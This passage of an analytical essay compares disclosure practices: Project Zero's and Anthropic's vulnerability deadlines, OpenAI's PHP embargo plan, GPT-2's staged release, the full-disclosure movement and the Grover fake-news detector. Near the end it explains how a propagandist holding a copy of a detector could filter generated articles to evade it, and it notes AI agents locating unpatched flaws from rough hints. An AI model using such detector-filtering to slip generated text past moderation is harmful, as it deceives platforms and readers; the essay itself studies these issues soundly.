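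If so, the 30 days for installing a patch no longer kept the details from capable attackers, and gave users a false sense of secrecy. Defenders still had to wait for the details, and Willis had conceded in 2021 that this would make it harder for them to judge the risk, test whether the patch worked and write software to detect attacks. These drawbacks were easier to accept when attackers also had to work to find the details.

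The problem is worse for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, because the fix may appear in the public code before users can install it. According to Schoen's figures for 2019 to 2021, programmers working on WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, took an average of 12 days to put a fix in the public code. Users then waited another 61 days for the update containing it. Firefox's developers hold back security fixes to shorten this period.

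A rough hint about an unpatched flaw may now be enough to find it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what a flaw was about, but whose AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps) found it before its public patch. One person's experience does not show how often this works, but it raises a doubt about announcing reports within a week, since an entry that names a product's image-processing code gives attackers a hint about where to point their agents. However, attackers would probably search popular image software anyway.

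A third reason for the new policy is workload. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Under the old rules, its staff had to agree with the vendor on whether each flaw was fixed, which could take several rounds of messages. Agreement was becoming harder to reach because some vendors now temporarily switch off the affected code, which may or may not count as a fix. The team will still track fixes, but publication will no longer depend on them, so software can apply the rule automatically.

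A few exceptions to the deadline remain. Flaws that attackers are already using come under a separate Google policy. The team will publish early if the vendor asks, and may do so if others have made the details public. It will still grant rare extensions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws it kept private for 216 days.

The AI company Anthropic, whose models find flaws in other people's software, announced a similar change three days later. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the same main reason, that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The new deadlines apply to reports sent from 1 January 2027. If a vendor does not respond, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

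| Policy | Deadline after the report | Publication of details if a patch comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days after the patch |
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | 90 days | at the deadline |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | at the deadline |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | at the deadline |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | 45 days after the patch |
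| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 30 days after the patch |

Anthropic has shortened the wait between a patch and publication but kept it, while Project Zero thinks the wait no longer serves its purpose. It may still hinder people who copy published attacks and would not bother to study a patch, even with a language model's help. Whether that justifies leaving defenders without the details for a month depends on how many such attackers remain.

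They also disagree about whether more serious flaws should have shorter deadlines. Anthropic gives vendors 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the others. Silvanovich argues that severity should not determine the deadline, because it affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it.

The expected harm from a day of delay depends on both how severe a flaw is and how likely attackers are to find it. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a computer is worse to leave open than one that crashes a program, even if attackers are equally likely to find them. But severity also makes it more dangerous to publish without a patch, which is a difficulty for Anthropic's rule. A shorter deadline for serious flaws therefore makes sense only if it gets vendors to finish the patch in time. The question matters less in practice for Project Zero, since it reports only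 flaws of substantial severity.

A deadline also has to be credible. Anthropic said it had not published some of its reports of high- and critical-severity flaws by the 90-day deadline, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Vendors who have seen Anthropic wait may expect it to do so again.

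### OpenAI's plan for flaws in widely shared software

A single deadline works best when one company can fix a flaw and send out the update, and is harder to apply when thousands of organisations each have to act. In August 2026 the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by more than 70% of websites by some estimates. Calif was using an OpenAI model in an OpenAI programme for open-source security. Another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one.

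The companies involved tried to keep the PHP flaws secret until patches were ready. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that they almost succeeded, but the process broke down in October. Many websites went offline as a precaution while they waited for the patches.

OpenAI drew on this experience for a five-stage plan, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes:

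1. The maintainers (the people responsible for the software), researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that need to prepare get early notice. A company that hosts websites might test a temporary defence, for example, and a security firm might write filters that block attacks.
3. The group brings in governments. For PHP this included the White House, CISA and international partners.
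4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

The maintainers decide who gets early notice. OpenAI suggests that they consider how far an organisation can protect others, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Each recipient gets only what its task requires, which may be a list of warning signs or a working exploit.

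The plan has no fixed publication date, unlike Project Zero's policy. The participants would reconsider their timetable if attackers began using the flaw, if the details leaked, if a public patch revealed the flaw, or if slow progress on the fix increased the danger. OpenAI has asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long the embargo should last and how to weigh notifying many people early against the risk of a leak.

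Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties before publication because, in its experience, doing so increases the risk of leaks, slows patches and leads to inconsistent decisions about whom to include. The PHP case partly supports that worry. But a patch for PHP does little good until website operators install it, and the two months of preparation gave some of them defences they would not otherwise have had. The case for telling more people early is much stronger for a flaw this widespread than for a flaw in one company's product. A final date would make it stronger still by preventing the group from repeatedly extending its own embargo.

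### Objections from vendors and volunteer maintainers

The oldest objection is that publishing before a patch exists gives more attackers the information they need. In *Google says it will be (a little) less evil over vulnerability disclosure*, the security writer Graham Cluley accepted the need to put pressure on vendors but asked why it required publishing working attack code. Project Zero replies that its sample code usually needs much more work before anyone can use it in an attack, and that defenders use it to test patches and recognise attacks.

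The first part of that reply is less convincing now that language models can do much of the remaining work. Cluley's suggestion also deserves a better test, because a public notice that a vendor has missed its deadline might embarrass the vendor almost as much as the full details would. Arora and colleagues measured the effect of making a flaw public but did not separate bare notices from attack code, so their result does not show whether a notice alone would work as well.

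Vendors raised further concerns when Project Zero consulted them about the 2026 policy. If the team shortened its deadline at once, attackers would learn of unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their systems. Vendors might also fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones that came without a deadline, and a company that could not meet the deadline might stop trying.

Project Zero is gradually reducing its deadline to 60 and then 30 days, which vendors will have to work much faster to meet. Of the 57 flaws listed as fixed in its 2026 log by 3 November, vendors had fixed 54 within 90 days, 36 within 60 and only 19 within 30. Six more had passed their deadlines without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Apple's flaw from February would have become public 13 days before its patch under the 60-day rule and 43 days before it under the 30-day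 rule. Vendors will presumably speed up as the deadlines shorten, but if they don't, Project Zero will publish many more unpatched flaws and can no longer argue that such cases are rare.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software lack a large company's staff, yet some maintain code that millions of people use. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells them that they decide the timeline for a report, which is hard to reconcile with a researcher who has already chosen a date.

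Maintainers also have more reports to deal with. In the first week of an open-source programme run by OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits, engineers found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The firm acknowledges that overstretched maintainers have to separate real flaws from plausible false alarms.

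The organisations sending the reports have offered help. Anthropic includes a patch or a temporary defence where possible, and agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings. Its new deadlines apply only to findings that a person has reviewed. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) promises that security engineers will review findings first.

A ready-made patch saves the maintainer from writing one, but writing the patch is often the quickest step. Across the three browsers Schoen studied, a fix took about nine days on average to reach the public code and another 37 to reach users in an update. A maintainer still has to check that a supplied patch works and does not break other programs, and then release it. Models may help with the checking too, but if a project releases updates every two months, receiving a patch on the first day will not by itself allow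 it to meet a 30-day deadline.

Some software takes longer to patch for reasons that no maintainer can change. Anthropic mentions critical infrastructure, where updates are difficult to install, and flaws in shared specifications that many products follow. In those cases it will agree on a timetable with the vendor. This exception is sensible, but it brings back the negotiation over timing that fixed deadlines were meant to replace. Vendors will have a reason to describe their systems as hard to update, and the researcher will need to judge whether they are right.

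### The need for someone to warn

All these policies assume that the researcher can warn someone who is able to fix the flaw, which is not always true even in computer security. OpenAI's open questions include what to do about old versions of software that no longer receive security updates. Some websites may still run such a version, but its developers may have no plans to fix it.

A researcher can still set a date for publishing a flaw in that software. But waiting 90 days makes users no safer unless someone agrees to write a patch or the website owners can use the time to replace the old version.

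## Releasing a model in stages and watching for misuse: GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a little-known research laboratory in San Francisco, had a language model called GPT-2 that it considered dangerous. A *language model* is a program that continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages, and it could turn an opening sentence into a page of fairly coherent prose. The laboratory feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse and spam. As with voice cloning, no patch could remove these harms, so there was nobody OpenAI could warn who could fix the problem.

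OpenAI published GPT-2 over nine months in four sizes, measured by the number of *parameters* (individual weights), starting with the smallest. The larger versions generally wrote better.

### The case for releasing in stages

Nobody can recall a model once it has been published. In 2020, when OpenAI explained why it would offer its next models through a service it controlled, it pointed out that a developer cannot adjust access to an openly released model that turns out to have harmful uses. If the danger is uncertain, starting with the version that can do the least harm is therefore safer, because if that release goes badly, the damage is limited and the developer can still withhold the larger versions.

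The small model also serves as a test. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the release (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), explains that the laboratory used what it learned from smaller versions to decide what to do with larger ones. If spammers had started using the smallest version within weeks, for example, OpenAI would have seen how they used it before releasing a better one.

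Staged release also gives other people time. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that researchers would use it to work on defences and that the public would learn to be somewhat more suspicious of written text. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) adds that it allows time to test the model for bias. People may also learn more from a weak model that anyone can try than from a warning, since they can see for themselves what a machine can write.

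Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave a further reason for the staged release in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He argued that if researchers ever build artificial general intelligence, they will need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and somebody has to create them. On this view, releasing GPT-2 in stages was worthwhile even if the model turned out to be harmless.

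The arguments for staged release do not require a countermeasure. The scientists who withheld the type H sequence were waiting for an antitoxin, and Project Zero's deadline is meant to hurry a patch. In a staged release, the developer publishes the next version when it judges that doing so adds little danger to what is already public, so it can release the full model without anyone having built a defence. Watching how each version is used helps the developer find out whether a defence is needed, but the developer cannot withdraw weights it has already published.

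### What OpenAI released, and when

OpenAI developed the plan as it went along. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the February announcement, described the decision to publish only a small version of GPT-2 as "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and said OpenAI would discuss the strategy again in six months. It did not mention further stages. In May, OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" and published the next size up.

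| 2019 | Version released (parameters) | Also published | Still withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Research paper; code for generating text | The three larger versions, the training data and the training code |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions; part of the training data; a simple detector | The two largest versions, which OpenAI shared with partners |
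| August | 774 million | A report on the release; a standard legal agreement for sharing models | The largest version, which partners were studying |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector; a description of the model's known problems; an updated report | None of the four versions |

(OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

A few journalists also had access to the full model before the February announcement. EFF, an American digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for giving it to them instead of to the public, and cited the headline "Brace for the robot apocalypse" as an example of the coverage that followed.

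In May, OpenAI judged that the 355-million-parameter version carried much less risk than the largest one and that many others could already train something similar. It listed the considerations behind the decision, including how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others might publish an equivalent, what uses it had seen, and the demand for beneficial uses. It did not say how much weight it gave each one, and admitted it was still uncertain about some.

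Four institutions studied versions of GPT-2 that OpenAI had not yet released to the public. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's writing, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied bias in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect its output. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, a partner could use the model only for approved internal research and could not share it. The partner had to report on its work every four weeks and send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

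This arrangement let OpenAI choose its own examiners and gave it a veto over what they published. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Researchers would then have less reason to fear losing access because of unflattering results.

### Whether readers believed the model

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch studied whether readers found GPT-2's writing credible. In their early work, a person picked the better samples, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. Solaiman and colleagues also compared model sizes. Readers found hand-picked samples from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. Samples from the two larger versions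 scored around 75%, which was statistically similar to the real articles.

Kreps and McCain then tested what the model could do without a person choosing the best results. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three largest versions, all continuing the first sentence of a newspaper article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and similar stray text. The researchers recruited 200 people online for each version. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the three ratings into a credibility score out of 10.

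| Version | Average credibility score | Gain over the next smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The smallest of the three models scored significantly lower than the other two. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, although Kreps and McCain expected it to become significant with more respondents. In November OpenAI said this small gain made it more inclined to release the full model.

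The average may be the wrong measure, because a propagandist can throw away the bad stories and publish the good ones. The largest version's best stories seemed somewhat better. Of its 200 readers, 19 gave it full marks, compared with 14 for the 774-million version, but a gap of five people could easily be chance. All the stories also came from one sentence about a distant event, and readers might be harder to fool about events in their own town.

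Many readers who noticed mistakes explained them away and rated a story as credible because it seemed plausible. One reader, however, objected that a story from the 355-million-parameter version had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Some respondents suspected "fake news", but none suggested in their written comments that the story had no human author. These responses came in the autumn, months after the February headlines, and give little sign that the public had used the time to adapt.

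OpenAI was right to consider in November how much worse the largest version would make things, given that the 774-million-parameter version was already public. But a developer that compares each version only with the last can approve a series of small steps that add up to a large one. The bigger jump in credibility came with the August release, and Kreps and McCain did not measure it in this way until after that release.

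### What extremists could do with it

To test a more specific fear, researchers at the Middlebury centre *fine-tuned* GPT-2, training it further on a small collection of texts so that it would imitate them. They made four versions, one each from manifestos by white supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist writings, and works by Marxist-Leninists. They had each version produce about 50 passages on the greatest danger facing the world, and compared the vocabulary and topics with those of the source texts.

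The passages mostly kept to their sources' ideology and quickly picked up its vocabulary. But there were lapses, for example when the white supremacist version called for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos had set out arguments against Christianity in order to rebut them.

The experiment showed that an extremist group with some technical skill could produce propaganda in its own style. It did not show that the propaganda would persuade anyone, and the centre had planned but not yet run a survey on whether readers could tell it from real propaganda. The experiment also revealed a problem for staged release. A developer cannot control what others train a model to do once its weights are published, so testing the model as published will miss some of the harm it can do.

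Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect. The centre tested a detector from Grover, a similar language model, on a small sample. It missed most of the fine-tuned passages but almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. The researchers thought such a detector could still be useful, because if it flagged even one or two per cent of an account's posts, that would be good reason to investigate the account.

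### The detector

A reliable detector of generated text would have been the closest thing to a countermeasure, and OpenAI worked on one throughout the nine months. The simple version it published in May distinguished the smallest model's writing from human writing with 88% accuracy, but the largest model's with only 74%. These figures rose to 97% and 93% when the model was set to choose only from its 40 most likely next words, but people misusing the model can choose a different setting.

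By November OpenAI had a much better detector, which recognised the largest version's text with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI tested it on 5,000 human-written passages and 5,000 by the model, each about 350 words long. Accuracy was lower on shorter passages and passed 90% only at around 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts. When OpenAI trained the detector on text from one setting and tested it on text from another, it sometimes did no better than chance, though training on a suitable mixture largely solved this.

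In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The difference between 95% and 99.9% matters a great deal when people write most of the posts.

Suppose a social network receives a million posts and 1% of them, or 10,000, come from a language model. A detector catches 95% of the synthetic posts and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It flags 9,500 synthetic posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five out of every six flagged posts were written by people.

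| | 95% detection, 5% false alarms | 99.9% detection, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic posts flagged | 9,500 | 9,990 |
| Synthetic posts missed | 500 | 10 |
| Human posts wrongly flagged | 49,500 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 16% | 91% |

The better detector catches only 490 more synthetic posts. Nearly all of its advantage comes from wrongly flagging 48,510 fewer human posts. If synthetic posts were rarer, making up one post in a thousand, even this detector would flag 999 of them along with 999 human posts, so half of its flags would be wrong.

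OpenAI's test could not reveal this problem by itself, because half of its passages were synthetic. With that mix, if a detector mislabels 5% of synthetic passages and 5% of human-written ones, 95% of the passages it flags are synthetic.

OpenAI concluded that 95% accuracy was too low for a detector to work alone. Platforms would have to combine it with human judgement and information about how a message was posted, such as how quickly its author typed it or how many accounts share an internet address. That information would remain useful as models improved, but the text itself was likely to get harder to detect. OpenAI published the detector to help researchers, and acknowledged that adversaries could use it to practise evading detection.

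### What the lack of misuse meant

In November OpenAI reported that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had monitored websites and anonymous forums where people spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns, and had consulted security experts and officials. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and it saw no sign that they were writing code. These discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted them. If so, OpenAI's warning had created a mild attention hazard.

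The lack of evidence of misuse could mean that GPT-2 was safe to publish, but it could also have resulted from poor monitoring. Solaiman and colleagues considered well-funded groups, such as those working for governments, most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse the model. OpenAI was least able to observe these groups, and it said it could not devote significant resources to countering them. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could run the model without leaving a record that OpenAI could check.

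GPT-2 may also have written too poorly to be worth misusing. It often drifted off topic, and a spammer who wanted thousands of convincing messages would still have needed people to check them. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models grew more coherent.

Five years later, Clark wrote in *Import AI 375*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, that every misuse OpenAI had predicted eventually happened, but mostly with far better models that came out much later. OpenAI had imagined what a malicious laboratory as skilled as itself might do. In practice, misuse became common only when simple interfaces let unskilled people use the technology. Clark also thought that the harm had so far been less serious than OpenAI expected, and that the most disruptive use, producing low-grade content to make money, was one OpenAI had not listed.

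Given this history, the model's poor quality is the most likely explanation, although some misuse may have gone unnoticed. That weakens the argument for using a small model as a test. If people begin to misuse a technology only once it is good and easy to use, then a few months without visible misuse of a weak version are weak evidence of how people will use a stronger one. The intervals between releases were also short. OpenAI had only about three months to watch the 774-million-parameter version before it published the full model, and Solaiman and colleagues noted that building a tool like GPT-2 into a working malicious operation takes time.

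OpenAI learned more from its partners' experiments than from its own monitoring. Clark singled out the comparison of synthetic and real news as helpful, and regretted that OpenAI had not done similar experiments for its other predictions, such as impersonation. The partners were studying versions that OpenAI had not yet released, so their work required a delay and a way to share the model privately. But they could have done it even if OpenAI had then published all four sizes on the same day instead of in stages.

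The early public releases gave OpenAI evidence of the model's benefits, as programmers used the small versions to build tools that completed code and corrected grammar. They also let outside researchers study detection without asking permission. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2 independently, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the larger versions slowed this research more than it slowed replication.

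### Going ahead without a stopping rule

OpenAI never specified in its announcements what would block the next release, such as a level of misuse, a credibility score or a detector accuracy. It came closest in August, when it said it planned to publish the full model within a few months but that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could plausibly change this.

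Without such a rule, almost any finding was compatible with going ahead. In August OpenAI released a model twice the size of the last one, and said in the same announcement that the research on readers made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In November the newer survey made it more inclined to publish, and it did so although detection was still unsolved by the standard it had suggested in August.

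A written rule could have changed the outcome. If OpenAI had announced in May that it would hold back any version whose hand-picked articles readers trusted about as much as a newspaper's, that rule would have stopped the last two releases, according to the figures in its own report. A rule requiring a 99.9% accurate detector would also have stopped the last release, and might have kept the model private for years.

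OpenAI had reasonable grounds not to commit to rules like these. It did not know in May which measurements would matter, and a threshold chosen then might have blocked the release of a harmless model. It also argued that publishing the largest version would help people detect its output, and that motivated groups could build their own. But it could have published a provisional threshold and explained any later change. Outsiders could then have seen whether the evidence had changed OpenAI's mind or whether it had planned to release the model regardless.

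There was also no rule for what to do if other developers released comparable models first. By November, others had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI kept to its schedule, saying it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release. By then the delay offered very little protection, and the remaining reason for it was the precedent it would set.

People outside OpenAI disagreed about the value of the precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an association to which OpenAI belonged, told MIT Technology Review that the release was "a useful experiment" that had exposed many subtle decisions about when and how to publish. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip company Nvidia, thought that it had achieved little, because others could easily replicate the work, but that later projects might benefit from the example. Some researchers resented the departure from normal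 practice, and Clark came to suspect that fewer of them would have built copies if OpenAI had simply published the model.

### What became of staged release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, cites GPT-2 as an example of treating systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It attributes this caution to the company's earlier belief that artificial general intelligence would arrive in one sudden jump, so the only way to prepare was to practise for that moment.

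Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 report and had since left the company, rejected this. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that nothing about the release depended on expecting a sudden jump. OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, the same approach it now recommended as *iterative deployment*. Brundage worried that, under the new account, people who raised concerns would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before a company would slow down.

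The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage, since they justify the delay by the risk of misuse and uncertainty about its size. Clark's remark about creating examples for the future shows that OpenAI saw GPT-2 partly as practice, but practice is useful whether the technology arrives suddenly or gradually.

OpenAI did not repeat the method with its next model. In June 2020 it began offering GPT-3 through an *API*, a service that lets other people's programs send text to a model running on the company's own computers. For developers of the most capable models, staged release now usually means giving the same model to more and more people, whereas OpenAI gave everyone larger and larger versions of GPT-2. If someone misuses a hosted model, the company can cut off that person's access, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2.

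The company can also see more of how people use the model. After two years of running the API, OpenAI reported that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". This supports the original idea of learning from real use before going further, as long as the developer can observe that use.

The advantage lasts only as long as the weights stay private. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

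## Publishing at once

Some researchers would publish a dangerous result as soon as it is ready, without an embargo or a weaker version first. They accept that this helps some attackers but think delay does more harm, because criminals or spies may already know the result while the people at risk do not. Computer security researchers developed this position in the 1990s, after years of private warnings that vendors often ignored.

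### The full-disclosure movement

In the early days of computer networks, people who found a flaw quietly told the vendor. From 1988, CERT/CC collected their reports, passed them on to vendors and published the details once a fix was available. Since the details stayed private until then, vendors had little reason to write one. Schneier (2001) recalls in the security newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that many flaws went unfixed for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish, or smeared those who announced a flaw, even if they gave no details.

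Small circles of trusted people did not keep secrets well either. Between 1989 and 1991, a mailing list called Zardoz sent details of security flaws to approved system administrators, and hackers regularly tried to get its archives.

In November 1993 Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could describe a flaw whether or not the vendor had responded. This became known as *full disclosure*. Its supporters wanted to publish details, including working code, because, according to Schneier, a vendor could deny a vague report and call a detailed one "theoretical" if it came without code. Customers also needed the code to check that a patch worked.

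Schneier illustrates what happens without publication with the case of Niels Ferguson, who found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video. Ferguson withheld the details for fear of prosecution under American copyright law, and Intel dismissed the flaw as theoretical. Potential buyers had to take either Ferguson's word or Intel's.

In a 2007 essay, Schneier gave an economic explanation for the vendors' behaviour. A flaw hurts a company's customers much more than it hurts the company, so the company treats it mainly as a publicity problem. Publishing the flaw makes the publicity worse, and the company can improve it only by releasing a patch.

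Delay also gives whoever holds the result the power to decide who is warned first, whereas full disclosure warns everyone at the same time. In 2001 CERT/CC gave vendors 45 days to fix a flaw but told its paying subscribers immediately, so organisations that could afford the fee were able to protect themselves while everyone else remained exposed without knowing it.

Microsoft led the opposition to full disclosure. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed its security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and blamed it for several outbreaks of malicious software, including Code Red and Nimda. According to the journalist Rob Buckley, Russ Cooper, who moderated another security mailing list, also thought that published details had made Code Red's successor more virulent. Buckley also cites people who said that hurried patches were often bad. In June 2001 Microsoft had to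 reissue a patch twice after an error in it made servers hang.

Schneier compares secrecy and publication using what he calls the *window of exposure*. On a graph of how dangerous a flaw is each day after its discovery, the total danger is the area under the line. Secrecy keeps the line low, whereas publication raises it but should bring it down sooner. For example, if a secret flaw causes one unit of harm a day and the vendor takes 300 days to fix it, the total harm is 300 units. If publication multiplies the daily harm by ten but gets the flaw fixed in 20 days, the total is only 200. But if nobody can fix the flaw, publication raises the line and it stays high.

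### Why most of the movement accepted a short warning

Schneier thought researchers should tell the vendor that they would publish in a few weeks, and then do so regardless, much as Project Zero does now. Most researchers came to accept this, and in 2007 Schneier described it as normal procedure.

He insisted that the private warning worked "only as long as full disclosure is the threat". In *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, Schneier (2025) repeated the point and urged companies to stop using agreements that forbid researchers to publish. Under such an agreement, researchers still warn the company but can't threaten to publish, which brings back the situation that Bugtraq was founded to end.

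Schneier also made exceptions to full disclosure. He thought it wrong to publish a flaw in a critical system, such as air traffic control, if nobody could easily fix it and attacks would do serious harm. He considered it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute attack tools that anyone could use without understanding them. Full disclosure alone therefore doesn't justify publishing a dangerous machine learning model at once. The model may fall under one of these exceptions if the harm can't be patched or if an amateur could easily run the model.

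### Rebuilding GPT-2

Critics of OpenAI relied heavily on arguments from computer security in the 2019 debate about language models. Shevlane and Dafoe identify three borrowed claims: that attackers can easily build their own model, that defenders need to study the attack, and that secrecy gives no real protection.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, set out to show that withholding a model was futile if others could replicate it. In late August 2019 they published their own version of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues stress that neither student had worked on language models before, and argue that an overwhelming number of other people could therefore do the same.

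The students followed OpenAI's description of how it had chosen web pages, collecting those linked to in Reddit posts with more than three upvotes. They removed duplicates, very short pages and text in other languages. They adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model, and trained their own on computing power donated by Google. They estimated that this training would cost about $50,000 at commercial prices. On most tests, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

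The students' replication of GPT-2 is good evidence that a government could have done the same, since any government can afford $50,000 and two capable programmers. It is much weaker evidence that a lone spammer could have. Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers, because many others have less money and skill. The students also had Grover's code, Google's computers and two professors as co-authors. The work was easy partly because other researchers had already published theirs.

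Solaiman and colleagues recount that another student, in Munich, rebuilt GPT-2 but kept the result private. In *Addendum*, a follow-up to the technical post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, the student admits to "several rookie mistakes", including letting test material mix with the training data, which makes a model look better than it is. So a claim to have rebuilt a model needs checking before anyone treats it as proof that withholding has failed.

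The argument that withholding research is futile also weakens the case for publication. If attackers can easily rebuild a model, so can well-equipped defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the job of defending against generated text may fall to companies like Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could make the discovery themselves. Publication would mainly help people without such resources, including both university researchers and fraudsters.

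Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that software disclosures are often delayed by only about a month, compared with several months for GPT-2. A month is roughly how long a vendor might need to write a patch, but nobody was writing a patch for GPT-2, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer a one-month delay to a nine-month one.

Withholding a language model eventually becomes futile because computing gets cheaper. By May 2024, anyone could train an equivalent of the smallest GPT-2 for $20, according to *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024).

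### Grover and the claim that the best generator is the best detector

Rowan Zellers, Ari Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. Grover can write an article from a headline and invent an author for it. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), they reported that readers trusted propaganda slightly more after Grover had rewritten it, rating it 2.42 out of 3 instead of 2.19.

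Grover was also the best tool for detecting its own articles. According to the paper's summary, it was 92% accurate, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors. The likely reason is that Grover avoids improbable words that people sometimes use. At each step it ranks the possible next words by probability and discards the least likely ones, which together might account for 4% of the total. If a person uses such words 4% of the time, the chance of writing 100 words without one is 0.96 to the power of 100, or less than 2%. An article with no such words is therefore suspicious, but detecting this requires identifying the words Grover would have discarded, which another copy of Grover can do best.

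Zellers concluded that keeping strong generators private would leave defenders without their best detector. The detailed results support this less strongly than the summary does:

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy on articles by the largest Grover |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT, a Google model for analysing text | 340 million | 68.0% |
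| Grover | 124 million | 71.3% |

The Grover model that scored 92% was about four times the size of the largest detectors it was compared with. Grover beat a GPT-2 of equal size by only about nine percentage points, so more than half of its lead over the smaller detectors came from its size.

In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Zellers argued that releasing the largest Grover gave little help to serious adversaries, who could train a bigger model themselves. The largest Grover had cost only about $35,000, including the data. But if adversaries did train a bigger model, the published Grover would be smaller than the model it had to detect, and smaller detectors did much worse against larger generators. Grover recognised news written by the largest GPT-2 with 96% accuracy without having trained on GPT-2's output, so it could detect a different model's writing, but the two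 models were the same size.

The detector also needed examples of the generator's articles to train on. Its 92% accuracy came after training on 5,000 of them. With a few hundred at most, accuracy stayed at around 50%, no better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller Grover raised it to about 78%. Publishing generators therefore helps defenders, but they could get this benefit from the smaller models alone.

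Like OpenAI's detector, a publicly released Grover could help attackers practise evading detection. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a test in which the Grover team discarded the articles that its detector caught. The remaining articles were harder to detect until the team trained the detector on many of them. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way before posting them.

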